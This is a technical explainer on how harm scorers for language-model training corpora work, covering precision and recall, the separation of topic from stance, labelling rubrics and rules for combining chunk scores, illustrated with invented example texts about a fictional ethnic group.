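# Depiction, Discussion and Endorsement of Harm in Document Harm Scoring

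## What document harm scorers do and why mentions of harm mislead them

A document harm scorer is a word list, a classifier or a prompted language model that gives each document in a training corpus, or each part of a document, a score or label for harm. The training corpus is the text a language model learns from, mostly web pages, along with books, papers and program code. Beam, a model released in 2026, learned from 23.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). No staff could read that much, so developers leave most decisions about individual documents to software.

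In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with over 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat filtering harmful content as an ordinary part of preparing a corpus, alongside removing duplicates and private data. The case for filtering is clearest when anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, because they can then retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful examples before training can prevent such retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

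Harm scores have uses besides removing documents. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored every document in a 500-billion-token corpus, then had a language model write short moral comments into the high-scoring documents and into an equal volume of harmless text. For comparison, they trained another model that learned nothing from the high-scoring documents. Both experiments depend on the same scorer identifying harmful documents correctly.

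### Three kinds of scorer

A blocklist is a list of words or web addresses whose presence marks a text for removal. The blocklist for C4, a widely used web corpus, came from the image company Shutterstock. It consists of sexual vocabulary, and a single match is enough to remove a text. A blocklist takes very little computation to run and anyone can read it through, but it ignores the sentence around the word.

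A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. Developers keep it small so that it can run over billions of pages. The classifier released with Dolma, an open corpus, uses FastText, which averages numerical representations of the words in a text and so loses most of their order. Other classifiers, such as HarmFormer from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, take word order into account. HarmFormer processes up to 1,024 tokens of a web page and labels it safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm.

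The third kind is a large language model with a prompt that defines harm and asks for a score. It can account for who is speaking and why, but it takes a lot of computing time. Minder and colleagues needed about 13,000 GPU hours to have a mid-sized model comment on 51.4 million documents. At the same rate, the 97 billion web pages that Reflection AI had left after deleting exact copies would take about 25 million hours. The comparison is loose because a score is shorter than a comment, but it explains why developers rarely run a large model on every page.

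Instead they often have the large model label a sample and train a small classifier on its labels. Reflection AI used this method to grade pages for quality rather than harm. Its engineers had a strong model label several hundred thousand pages, trained a small classifier on those labels, and tested it on a few deliberately difficult cases, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. Given one good page and one bad page from that set, the classifier ranked the good one higher 91% of the time. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open classifier, did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. One drawback of this method is that the small classifier also learns the large model's labeling errors.

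### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most scorers output a number. The classifier that Minder and colleagues used scores texts from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and they treated any score of 3 or higher as harmful. That cut-off is the threshold, and a text that reaches it is flagged.

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, of which 50 are harmful under the developer's definition. The scorer flags 100 documents, and 40 of those are harmful. The other 60 are acceptable under the definition, so they are false positives. The 10 harmful documents that the scorer missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the scorer flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. If the developer raises the threshold, the scorer might flag only 40 documents, 30 of them harmful. Precision would then rise to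 75% and recall would fall to 60%.

Precision also depends on how rare harm is. If the same 50 harmful documents are in a corpus of 10,000, the same scorer at its first threshold still finds 40 of them. But it wrongly flagged 60 of 950 acceptable documents before, and at that rate it will wrongly flag about 630 of 9,950. Precision falls from 40% to roughly 6%. A good result on a test set may therefore not hold on the open web. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 for HarmFormer on toxic text, but documents in that project were chosen partly for their harms and topics. Toxic pages are probably scarcer in an ordinary crawl.

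An audit by Minder and colleagues suggests how far precision can fall in real use. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, rescored 975 documents that their classifier had given the top score of 5. It rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign (0 or 1). Typical false positives were domain-registration lookups, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code. Of the documents the classifier had scored 3, 85% received a lower score from Opus, which would have put them below the threshold. Because no people rescored the documents, these figures measure only disagreement between two models. Still, safety data sheets exist to prevent poisoning, which supports the lower scores for them. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it does not estimate how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

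*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for the smaller datasets that refine a model after its main training, scores each text with a small toxicity classifier and applies two thresholds. In its sample configuration, texts that score below 0.1 pass, those above 0.5 are rejected, and only those in between go to a large language model for a second check. The developers advise raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal and social-science collections, because such text discusses sensitive topics without being toxic. This saves money on second checks, but the tool still rejects a clinical text that scores 0.6 without sending it to the larger model.

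### Use, mention and the relation of a text to harm

Part of the difficulty involves what philosophers of language call the use-mention distinction. To *use* a word is to say something with it, and to *mention* it is to quote it or talk about it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quotation cites Donald Davidson's recollection that he was warned as a student against "the sin of confusing the use and mention of expressions".

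Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, brought the distinction between use and mention to harm detection. They define a mention as words used to refer to some property of those same words, such as who said them or whether anyone should. Counterspeech, which answers hateful or false claims, contains many mentions because it is hard to rebut a claim without repeating it. Reporters, teachers, witnesses and people who prepare legal filings also need to repeat such claims. In 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply, the longest run of words common to both averaged 3.44 words, and a scorer that reacts to those words will react to both texts. It can't rely on quotation marks to tell them apart, because people often leave them out in informal writing online. Even GPT-4, the most accurate model tested but now an old one,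 mistook some of the replies for hate speech or misinformation.

Use and mention do not settle everything. A writer can quote a slogan in order to applaud it. A recipe for a poison works just as well inside quotation marks. And in a novel a character uses the hateful words while the novelist, who put them there, may despise them. What matters in these cases is stance, the attitude of the text's author, as opposed to that of a quoted speaker or a character, towards the harm. It helps to separate four relations that a text can have to harm:

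- Depiction shows harm happening, as a novel, a testimony or a news report does.
- Discussion informs about harm, analyses it, treats it or opposes it.
- Endorsement recommends, praises or justifies harm.
- Instruction tells a reader how to do harm, whatever the author thinks of it.

One document can combine several of these. A thriller that includes a working bomb design both depicts harm and provides instructions for it, so a developer who wants to keep fiction but remove bomb designs has to decide whether to keep the thriller.

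### Five short texts

The following texts are inventions, as are the people in them, the Orlans, and the slur for them, "mudfeet".

- (A) A web page: "The mudfeet have had their time here. Drive them out of the valley, every family, before the snow comes."
- (B) A fact-check: "In a leaflet this week a local group wrote that the 'mudfeet' own a third of the valley's farms and called on residents to drive them out. The land registry puts the share at 4%."
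- (C) A novel: "Captain Rusk leaned across the table. 'Drive the mudfeet out,' he said. 'Every family.' Ilse thought of her grandmother and did not look up."
- (D) A court record: "The witness testified that the accused stood on the town hall steps and shouted, 'Drive the mudfeet out, every family.'"
- (E) An essay: "I have the warmest regard for our Orlan neighbours. But two peoples cannot share one valley, and a firm date for their departure, with no exceptions, would be the kindest course for all of us."

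Take a developer who wants to flag endorsement, and a blocklist with "mudfeet" on it.

| Text | Relation to harm | Result from the word list | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, web page | Endorsement | Flags | Correct |
| B, fact-check | Discussion | Flags | False positive |
| C, novel | Depiction | Flags | False positive |
| D, court record | Depiction | Flags | False positive |
| E, essay | Endorsement | Passes | False negative |

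Precision is one in four and recall one in two. Editing the list does not help. Removing "mudfeet" makes the list miss A as well, and adding "departure" catches E but also flags every railway timetable in the corpus. A classifier could do better, because it can weigh the other words. But if the slur appears mostly in hateful pages in its training data, the slur will be the best single clue available, and B, C and D all contain it. The result also depends on what the scorer is meant to flag. A developer who wanted to flag every appearance of a slur would count B, C and D as correct and would not need the scorer to flag E.

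Real filters make comparable errors. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how clinicians scrape a wart to examine it. None of the four flagged advertising copy for cannabis sweets, which one annotator described as a soft invitation to use the drug. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This figure does not estimate the error rate over a whole corpus, because the researchers picked the 500 to over-represent cases on which the automated systems disagreed, and the students saw single sentences without the page around them.

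### What developers report about their filters

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English-language models and sorted the methods they found into eight strategies.

| Strategy | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Takes text only from trusted collections | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Picks pages by a rule of thumb, such as votes on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
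| Quality-based | Keeps pages that resemble a trusted collection | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes pages that a classifier scores as toxic | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
| Rule-based | Removes text by word list or other fixed rule | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| Address blocklist | Removes pages from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | Involves people in choosing or labelling text | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
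| Safety policy | Follows the developer's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of any such filter in the documents for ten more models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral. The companies may still have used one.

The quality-based strategy is a poor substitute for a harm scorer. Stranisci and Hardmeier rebuilt such a filter, using pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged.

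The strategies that look for harm flag different text. Profanity-check, an open classifier that the builders of another corpus, the Pile, had used, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that the five most frequently matched entries in a hate-speech word list were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". Their test covered only sentences that name a person, so it probably included more mentions of marriage than the web at large. Still, "married to" is not a sign of hatred, and a sentence containing "slave" may well come from a history book.

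Developers have also become less open about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe how the builders of corpora such as C4 published their filters along with the data, but developers later gave only general statements. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers".

The 2026 Beam report follows the same pattern, with only one paragraph in more than 150 pages on safety filtering before training. In it, Reflection AI says that it automatically removed sexual and other unsuitable content, scrubbed sensitive personal data, and plans to use detection tailored to individual harms for future models. The paragraph doesn't give a scorer, threshold or error rate. An appendix lists a count of blocked words and a website blocklist among the signals that the company computed for each web page. The report does give a precision of 98.2% and a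 recall of 96.5% for the detector that drops blank pages from scanned documents.

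## Writing labels that separate topic from stance

Some research groups publish their rubrics, the written definitions that people or language models follow when they label a text. A rubric limits every later step, because a classifier can learn only the distinctions its labels contain. If a page that helps people through suicidal thoughts gets the same label as a page that recommends suicide, a classifier trained on those labels isn't trained to distinguish them.

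### Rating suitability for a general audience

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wrote a 0-to-5 rubric for rating a text's "appropriateness for public use, educational environments, or general audiences". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, applied the rubric to a sample of web pages, and the researchers used the results to train a classifier for a 600-billion-token corpus.

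| Score | Examples of what qualifies |
|---|---|
| 0 | No profanity, adult themes, violence or references to illegal activity |
| 1 | Mild profanity; passing references to alcohol or stressful topics |
| 2 | Minor insults; medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer; brief mentions of politics or religion |
| 3 | Stereotypes about groups; moderate violence; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
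| 4 | Slurs aimed at people; extremist beliefs; detailed references to illegal activity; encouragement of self-harm or violence |
| 5 | Hate speech and threats; promotion of harmful acts or instruction in them; disclosure of private personal data |

A text gets the highest score that applies, so a single sentence can decide the score of a long page.

The author's attitude matters near the top of the scale, where encouraging self-harm scores 4 and promoting harmful acts scores 5. Lower down, the subject alone is enough to raise the score. A biography that mentions in passing that a poet took his own life scores 3, the same as a page of ethnic stereotypes. Level 4 also covers slurs, extremist beliefs and detailed references to illegal activity, which would include much crime reporting. These choices are sensible for someone picking pages for a school website, but no threshold works for a developer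 who wants to remove endorsement. A cut-off of 3 flags the biography, 4 would flag much crime reporting, and 5 misses text that encourages self-harm.

The same problem occurs with the five invented texts about the Orlans. The web page that calls for driving them out (A) scores 5. The court record (D) probably scores at least 3, because it mentions a crime. The polite essay (E) could easily also score 3, since that level includes prejudiced remarks "without aggressive intent". GPT-4o-mini also gave a short reason for each score, but the rubric's sample reasons, such as "hate speech" and "financial advice", identify the topic but not the author's position.

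Maini and colleagues wanted as little unsafe text as possible in the data they treated as safe, so they favoured recall over precision and took the higher score when two classifiers disagreed. They also had a model rewrite flagged pages instead of simply discarding them, so a false positive does less damage.

### A separate label for discussion

*Towards Safer Pretraining*, by a team at Microsoft, has a rubric with three labels. Safe text has nothing to do with the listed harms. Topical text deals with a harm in a neutral, critical or educational way. Toxic text promotes the harm or helps people cause it. A page can be Topical for one kind of harm and Safe for the rest.

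| Kind of harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral records of extremist activity; teaching against hate | Promotion of ethnic hatred; endorsement of terrorism |
| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories; reporting on misinformation | Health disinformation; political radicalisation |
| Sexual content | Clinical resources; artistic nudity | Sexual exploitation; text that makes non-consensual acts seem normal |
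| Illegal activities | Ethical hacking tutorials; debate on drug policy | Guides to fraud; promotion of darknet markets |
| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes; clinical guidelines | Romantic accounts of suicide; pro-anorexia communities |

The Topical column resembles the exceptions that online platforms make to their rules. YouTube, for instance, allows some otherwise prohibited material when its context is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic. Such material is common in web corpora. The Microsoft team had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of three sources. It labelled 10.6% of pages Topical and 3.9% Toxic in FineWeb, a large open corpus, and 6.8% and 2.1% in C4. A scorer that could not distinguish the two labels would therefore flag about three Topical pages for every Toxic one.

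To test the prompt that contained this rubric, the team started with a million random pages from Common Crawl. They used a deliberately over-inclusive prompt to narrow these to about 50,000 candidates, then assembled a test set of 491 pages across topics, including some unrelated pages. Two specialists with more than five years' experience labelled each page independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The specialists then discussed the pages they disagreed on and tightened the guidelines.

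With GPT-4o, the prompt identified Toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer, reached 0.80 and 0.51. The team had refined the prompt to do well on this collection, so its scores on new pages would probably be somewhat lower. The collection also has only 12 pages that are Toxic for self-inflicted harm, so each one the prompt misses lowers recall in that category by about eight percentage points.

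The same prompt did much worse with other models. Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the Toxic pages, Gemma 2 found 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. All of these models are now old, and 3% is so low that the model may have failed to answer in the required format. Still, a developer who switches to a new labelling model needs to repeat the test, because the old prompt may not work.

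The team trained HarmFormer on 253,000 pages labelled with the prompt. The HarmFormer scores given earlier come from other pages labelled the same way, so they measure only how well it reproduces the prompt's labels. A more independent test used 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published with its own labels. HarmFormer's recall on these was 0.84, but its precision was only 0.64, compared with 0.88 on the prompt-labelled pages. Some of the drop may be due to length, because HarmFormer learned from whole web pages and these texts are single sentences.

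### Scales that combine several questions

Other rubrics consider more aspects of a text. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) built *BingoGuard*, a guardrail model that labels the prompts and answers of a deployed system rather than training documents. With help from ethics specialists, they listed seven ways one answer can be worse than another. Three concern how the answer relates to harm: whether its intention is educational or malicious, whether it discusses, instructs or endorses, and whether it warns against the harm or supports it. The others are how many people the harm would affect, whether the answer is harmful in every context, whether it reports facts or gives opinions, and how graphic it is.

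Yin and colleagues then combined all seven into a single scale from 0 (safe) to 4 (extreme risk), with separate definitions for 11 topics. This step loses much of the information. Under violent crime, level 3 includes both instructions for injuring people and references to terrorist attacks and genocides "without endorsement or glorification". A history of the Rwandan genocide could therefore get the same score as a guide to assault.

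The levels are also hard to apply. At least three people labelled each answer in a sample of 200, and their agreement was 0.67 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-4o, shown five examples, had an average F1 of 54.3 out of 100 across the levels (F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low). An eight-billion-parameter model that Yin and colleagues trained for the task reached 78.4. They could not infer severity from a model's confidence, because both their own model and Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model, gave "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 at every harmful level.

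*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) gives each document 18 separate labels, on the grounds that a single score mixes up different qualities. Its safety label still mixes several. The possible values are safe, mild concerns, not safe for work, harmful and illegal. "Not safe for work" covers graphic medical descriptions as well as pornography, and "harmful" covers both hate speech and dangerous how-to guides. The rubric includes a note that "intent matters" and contrasts educational discussion with promotion, but the labeller has nowhere to record which of the two a text is.

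The other labels make up for some of this. One records the type of content, with 18 values, including news report, opinion, creative writing and legal document. A developer could use it to separate harmful opinion pieces from harmful court documents.

Separate labels also take less compute than one might expect. Idahl and colleagues had large models apply the full rubric, about 8,000 words long, to a sample of documents, and then trained small models that need only a short prompt. The largest of the small models labels a million documents in about 10 hours on one modern GPU. At that rate, labeling the 97 billion pages in Reflection AI's corpus would take about a million GPU hours, a twenty-fifth of the earlier estimate for having a mid-sized model comment on each page. The quality of the labels is less certain, because Idahl and colleagues compared them with labels from another model, Gemini-3-Pro,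 instead of with people's. They have also not yet tested whether filtering by these labels improves a trained model.

### Labels for counter-speech and slurs

Researchers who study online abuse have long had to separate hateful words from hateful uses of them. In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) labelled about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments using six main categories. Three are for abuse of identity groups, of people for an affiliation such as a political party, and of individuals. The other three are counter-speech, non-hateful uses of slurs, and neutral text. Within abuse they also have a label for glorification, which is close to endorsement because it covers text that "explicitly glorifies, justifies or supports" hateful acts, organisations or people.

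A separate label for non-hateful uses of slurs is worth having because they are common. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) draws on a collection of 40,000 Reddit comments that all contain a slur. Annotators labelled only 51% of them derogatory, so in that collection the presence of a slur was a poor indicator of hostility.

Counter-speech is a more difficult category. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) objects that Vidgen and colleagues count all counter-speech as non-abusive, even though a reply to hatred can itself be hateful, as when the two sides in a war abuse each other. Vidgen and colleagues did let annotators give a comment several labels, so an abusive rebuttal could count as both abuse and counter-speech. A developer who allows only one label per document would have to choose between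 the two. A document therefore needs separate labels for whether it opposes someone else's hatred and whether it expresses hatred of its own.

### Instructions that take no stance

Even a perfect stance label would miss some dangerous text. A page could set out the steps for making a nerve agent in the neutral style of a laboratory manual, without recommending that anyone make it, and a poisoner could still follow them. Adding a warning would not make the steps less dangerous. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which labels the written reasoning of language models, uses the term "performative safety" for disclaimers that accompany content that is still harmful.

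The three labels in *Towards Safer Pretraining* only partly solve this. The paper labels guides to fraud Toxic and ethical hacking tutorials Topical, but a tutorial on testing a network's defences may contain the same commands as a guide to breaking into one. The difference in purpose matters to a developer who is worried about the attitudes a model picks up. It matters much less to one who wants to keep a capability out of the model, because the commands are then the problem regardless of who wrote them or why. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with this second aim.

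Detail therefore needs its own measure. One could be modeled on the privacy levels in *BingoGuard*, which rise from discussion of an attack to general instructions, then detailed instructions, then instructions a reader could act on immediately.

### Asking for intent before harm

A scorer could also write down a text's apparent purpose before deciding whether the text is harmful. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested this idea on requests to chatbots. To find difficult cases, they trained a classifier on part of a public dataset of such requests, then selected 1,275 other requests on which it was unsure. For each request, annotators wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve and then judged whether the request was harmful.

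The researchers trained several classifiers on these annotations. The most accurate was an eight-billion-parameter model that had to state the user's intent before giving its verdict. In training, it was rewarded only when its verdict was correct, and the size of the reward depended on how closely its statement of intent matched the human one. It averaged an F1 of 0.836 across five outside test sets. A version that also had to state the intent but was rewarded only for its verdict and format averaged 0.818, and GPT-5.4 without special training averaged 0.815. The improvement is small and may not carry over to documents, because someone who writes to a chatbot usually wants something from it, while there may be no comparable intent behind a web page.

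In a few cases, a simpler version of the classifier correctly described a request's intent as harmless but still called the request harmful, apparently because of alarming keywords. A developer can avoid this mismatch by having the model fill in only the individual fields, such as intent, and computing the final decision from them with a fixed rule.

### A scheme with five fields

A scheme built along these lines has five fields:

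- **Topic:** the kinds of harm that the text mentions, from a fixed list, with as many entries as apply.
- **Author's stance:** endorses, opposes, neither or unclear, recorded separately for each topic.
- **Attribution:** whose words express the harmful idea, which may be the author's, a quoted source's or a character's.
- **Usable detail:** none, general, partial or complete, according to how much of what a reader would need to carry out the harm is on the page.
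- **Genre:** news, opinion, fiction, legal record, reference and so on.

Attribution and stance need separate fields because people sometimes quote with approval. If a website printed Captain Rusk's line from the novel (C) under the heading "Words to live by", the words would still be a character's, but the page's author would be endorsing them. Genre also needs its own field because it does not determine stance. A novel can be propaganda, and a news site can publish a call to violence.

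Vidgen and colleagues had annotators highlight the words that justified each label for abuse, counter-speech or a slur. A similar rule is worth using for stance labels, because a reviewer can check a label quickly if the labeller has to point to the words that express the stance.

The five texts come out like this:

| Text | Topic | Author's stance | Attribution | Usable detail | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
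| A, web page | Ethnic hatred | Endorses | Author | None | Opinion |
| B, fact-check | Ethnic hatred | Neither | Quoted source | None | News |
| C, novel | Ethnic hatred | Unclear | Character | None | Fiction |
| D, court record | Ethnic hatred | Neither | Quoted source | None | Legal record |
| E, essay | Ethnic hatred | Endorses | Author | None | Opinion |

The fact-check is harder to label than it looks because it corrects the leaflet's figure for farm ownership but never says that driving the Orlans out would be wrong. A labeller could reasonably choose "opposes", on the view that rebutting hateful propaganda is a way of opposing it. The guidelines should include examples to settle such cases, although both answers lead to the same decision here. A few sentences are not enough to determine the novel's stance. Ilse's reaction hints at sympathy for the Orlans, but the rest of the book could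 confirm or contradict that.

The topic column is the same for all five texts, so a scorer that uses only topic cannot separate them. A developer who wants to remove endorsement can flag every text whose stance is "endorses", which flags only A and E. A developer who wants to keep dangerous capabilities out can flag partial or complete detail on listed topics, whatever the stance. That rule flags none of the five texts, but it does flag the page on nerve agents. Either developer can switch to the other's rule without relabeling the corpus.

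A hand-labelled table shows that the fields can express these distinctions, but not that a model can fill them in correctly. Recent models still react to surface features. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of harmless news comments that did not contain the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A developer would need to test each field separately, because a model could be good at recognising genre and poor at judging stance.

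### Whether a page reveals its author's intent

Stance is the hardest field to fill in. Some would say that nobody can do it reliably, because a page contains the author's words but not the author's intentions. There is evidence for this view. Vidgen and colleagues give the example of "orange man bad", which looks like an insult to Donald Trump but mocks his critics. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) describes Reddit comments that seem hateful until the reader sees the comment they answer. When Ferrao and colleagues had more than one person judge whether the same request was safe or harmful, agreement was only 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

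The stance field can record the position that a reasonable reader would take the text to express, instead of the author's private intention. That position is also more relevant for a training document, since a language model learns from the words on the page and has no access to the author's intention. If nearly everyone reads a satirical essay as sincere, "endorses" is a fair label for it, even if the author was joking.

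People can also agree on such judgements more closely than the 0.55 found by Ferrao and colleagues, who deliberately chose requests that had confused a classifier. Two specialists labelled web pages for *Towards Safer Pretraining* according to whether each page discussed a harm or promoted it, and their agreement was 0.77. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but the second comes from material much closer to a training corpus.

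Missing context is harder to fix. Vidgen and colleagues had annotators read each comment in its thread and note whether they had needed the thread to label it. A web crawl may save a comment without its thread. If the comment can't be labeled without the thread, the right label is "unclear", and the developer then has to decide how to handle those pages, perhaps with a slower, more careful check.

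None of these projects measured how many pages of ordinary web text would end up there. A developer could get a first estimate by having two people fill in the stance field for a few hundred pages from the corpus and counting the pages on which they disagree or cannot decide. If that happened on a third of the pages, stance would be too unreliable to use for automatic removal.

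## Choosing what to score: token, sentence, passage or document

Developers have to choose a scoring unit, the stretch of text that receives one score. It can be a token, a sentence, a passage or the whole document, and the right label can depend on the choice. A web crawl can separate a comment from its thread, but developers also split pages that arrive whole, because many classifiers accept only a few hundred words at a time and people can label a sentence faster than a page.

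Suppose the fact-check about the Orlans (B) also printed the leaflet's slogan in full: "Drive them out of the valley, every family, before the snow comes." In the article, the slogan is quoted in order to rebut it, but the sentence is identical to the call to action on the hateful web page (A). A scorer given only that sentence has to label both the same way, and more training will not help. Scoring sentences separately can also make a harmful text look harmless. The polite essay (E) opens with warm regard for "our Orlan neighbours", which is friendly on its own. It ends by calling for "their departure", but the last sentence alone doesn't make clear who has to leave.

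Scoring the whole document avoids these errors but causes others. A walking guide might have 50 passages, one of which urges residents to expel the Orlans. The other 49 are harmless, so a scorer that judges the overall impression could easily label the guide harmless. Even if the scorer notices the passage, a single label doesn't record where it is, so the developer has to keep or drop all 50.

Some annotation tasks mix sentence and document scoring. Stranisci and colleagues showed their two annotators single sentences but asked, "Would you remove this document?" The annotators gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. An annotator might want to remove an objectionable sentence but keep the rest of the document, and couldn't record that judgment by answering yes or no.

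### Combining the scores of parts

A developer who scores parts but removes whole documents needs an aggregation rule, which turns the scores of the parts into one document score. Let a document have n parts with scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1. Four common rules for the document score S are:

- **Maximum:** S = max(s₁, …, sₙ)
- **Mean:** S = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- **Share above a threshold t:** S = (number of parts with a score of at least t) / n
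- **Top-k mean:** S = (sum of the k highest scores) / k

The top-k mean equals the maximum when k is 1 and the mean when k is n. The next table applies the rules to three invented documents of 50 passages each, with t = 0.5 and k = 3. The first is the walking guide, with one passage scored 0.9 and 49 scored 0.02. The second is a history of the valley that quotes three hateful speeches, and a careless scorer also gives each speech 0.9. The third is a crude but harmless forum page where every passage scores 0.4.

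| Document | Maximum | Mean | Share above 0.5 | Top-3 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking guide with one call for expulsion | 0.90 | 0.038 | 2% | 0.31 |
| History with three quoted speeches | 0.90 | 0.073 | 6% | 0.90 |
| Crude forum page | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 |

Under the mean, the walking guide scores 0.038, barely above the 0.02 it would score without the harmful passage, and the forum page scores ten times as high as the guide. Under the maximum, the guide scores well above the forum page but the same as the history, and the other three rules rank the history above the guide. No aggregation rule can correct passage scores that fail to distinguish quotation from endorsement.

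### How errors add up in long documents

Scoring a document by its highest-scoring sentence also produces more false positives as documents get longer. If a scorer wrongly flags a share p of harmless sentences, and its errors are independent, this rule flags a harmless document of n sentences with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the rule flags 39.5% of harmless 50-sentence documents and 86.6% of harmless 200-sentence ones. To keep the rate for 50-sentence documents down to 1%, the scorer could wrongly flag only about one in 5,000 harmless sentences.

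Requiring more evidence helps, at least on paper:

| Rule for flagging a document | 10 sentences | 50 sentences | 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged sentence | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| At least two flagged sentences | 0.4% | 8.9% | 59.5% |
| At least 5% of sentences flagged | 9.6% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |

Each percentage is the share of harmless documents that a rule flags. The 5% rule seems to work very well for long documents, but it would also pass the walking guide, because one harmful passage in 50 is only 2%. The maximum rule is much better at finding harm. If its misses are independent, a scorer that catches only half of harmful sentences still catches 97% of documents that contain five.

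Real errors are not independent, because the sentences in a document share a subject and vocabulary. A scorer that gets one sentence wrong is likely to get others wrong too. In the extreme case, it gets either every sentence in a document wrong or none, and the maximum rule then flags 1% of harmless documents, whatever their length.

For a more realistic, intermediate case, suppose 5% of harmless documents deal with a sensitive subject such as ethnic violence. The scorer wrongly flags 20% of the sentences in those documents and none elsewhere, so its error rate over all harmless sentences is still 1%. With 50 sentences per document, the maximum rule flags 5% of harmless documents instead of 39.5%. But these are practically all the harmless documents on the sensitive subject, since the chance that one has no flagged sentences is about 1 in 70,000. The stricter rules hardly help, because a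 typical document on the subject has ten wrongly flagged sentences, enough to meet both the two-sentence rule and the 5% rule.

When false positives cluster on one subject, a filter can remove nearly everything that discusses it while the overall false positive rate still looks acceptable. A developer can detect this by measuring the rate separately for each topic and genre, on whole documents of realistic length.

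### Units and rules in use

C4's blocklist removes a page if it contains a single listed word. This is the maximum rule applied to words: each word scores 0 or 1, and the page takes the highest score. If listed words appeared harmlessly at random, on average once every 10,000 words, the rule would remove about 5% of harmless 500-word pages, 39% of harmless 5,000-word pages, and almost every harmless 100,000-word novel.

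Dolma's classifier can score one sentence at a time, as it did in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues. A developer can then delete a sentence and keep the rest of the page. That would suit the walking guide, but deleting the slogan from the fact-check would leave the rebuttal without the claim it responds to.

*Towards Safer Pretraining*, a paper from a Microsoft team, tested Perspective on web pages, which are much longer than the comments Perspective usually scores. The team split each page into chunks of 500 characters, roughly 80 words, and used the highest chunk score as the page's score. They chose a threshold of 0.4 on separate development data. Splitting after a fixed number of characters can separate "the accused shouted" from the words he shouted. Overlapping the chunks by a sentence or two reduces this risk.

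The maximum score across many short chunks tends to be higher than the score of one long text, so a developer who changes the chunk length has to reset the threshold. Taking the maximum also couldn't make up for gaps in what Perspective had learned. The team attributes Perspective's low recall to training mainly on hate, sexual content and bias. Yue and Vance note that Google will end the service at the end of 2026, so developers who rely on it need a replacement anyway.

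Maini and colleagues split each text into chunks as long as the smaller of their two classifiers could read and kept the highest chunk score. The final score was the higher of that and a score from the other classifier, Qwen 2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model. This method wrongly flags a harmless page if either classifier does. If each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pages, independently, the pair would flag 9.75%. The researchers found that the combination gave too many harmless pages a score above 0.

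The compared models made some strange mistakes. One scored an article about sunglasses with a motorised shade 4 for self-harm and radiation, and another scored Christmas worksheets 3 for "illegal activity". Under a maximum rule, one such mistake is enough to set a page's score.

Their instructions for rewriting flagged pages also work at the sentence level, requiring every sentence to be safe when read in isolation. Text written this way should pass a sentence scorer, but few rebuttals, testimonies or novels could meet the same standard.

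#### Truncation and long inputs

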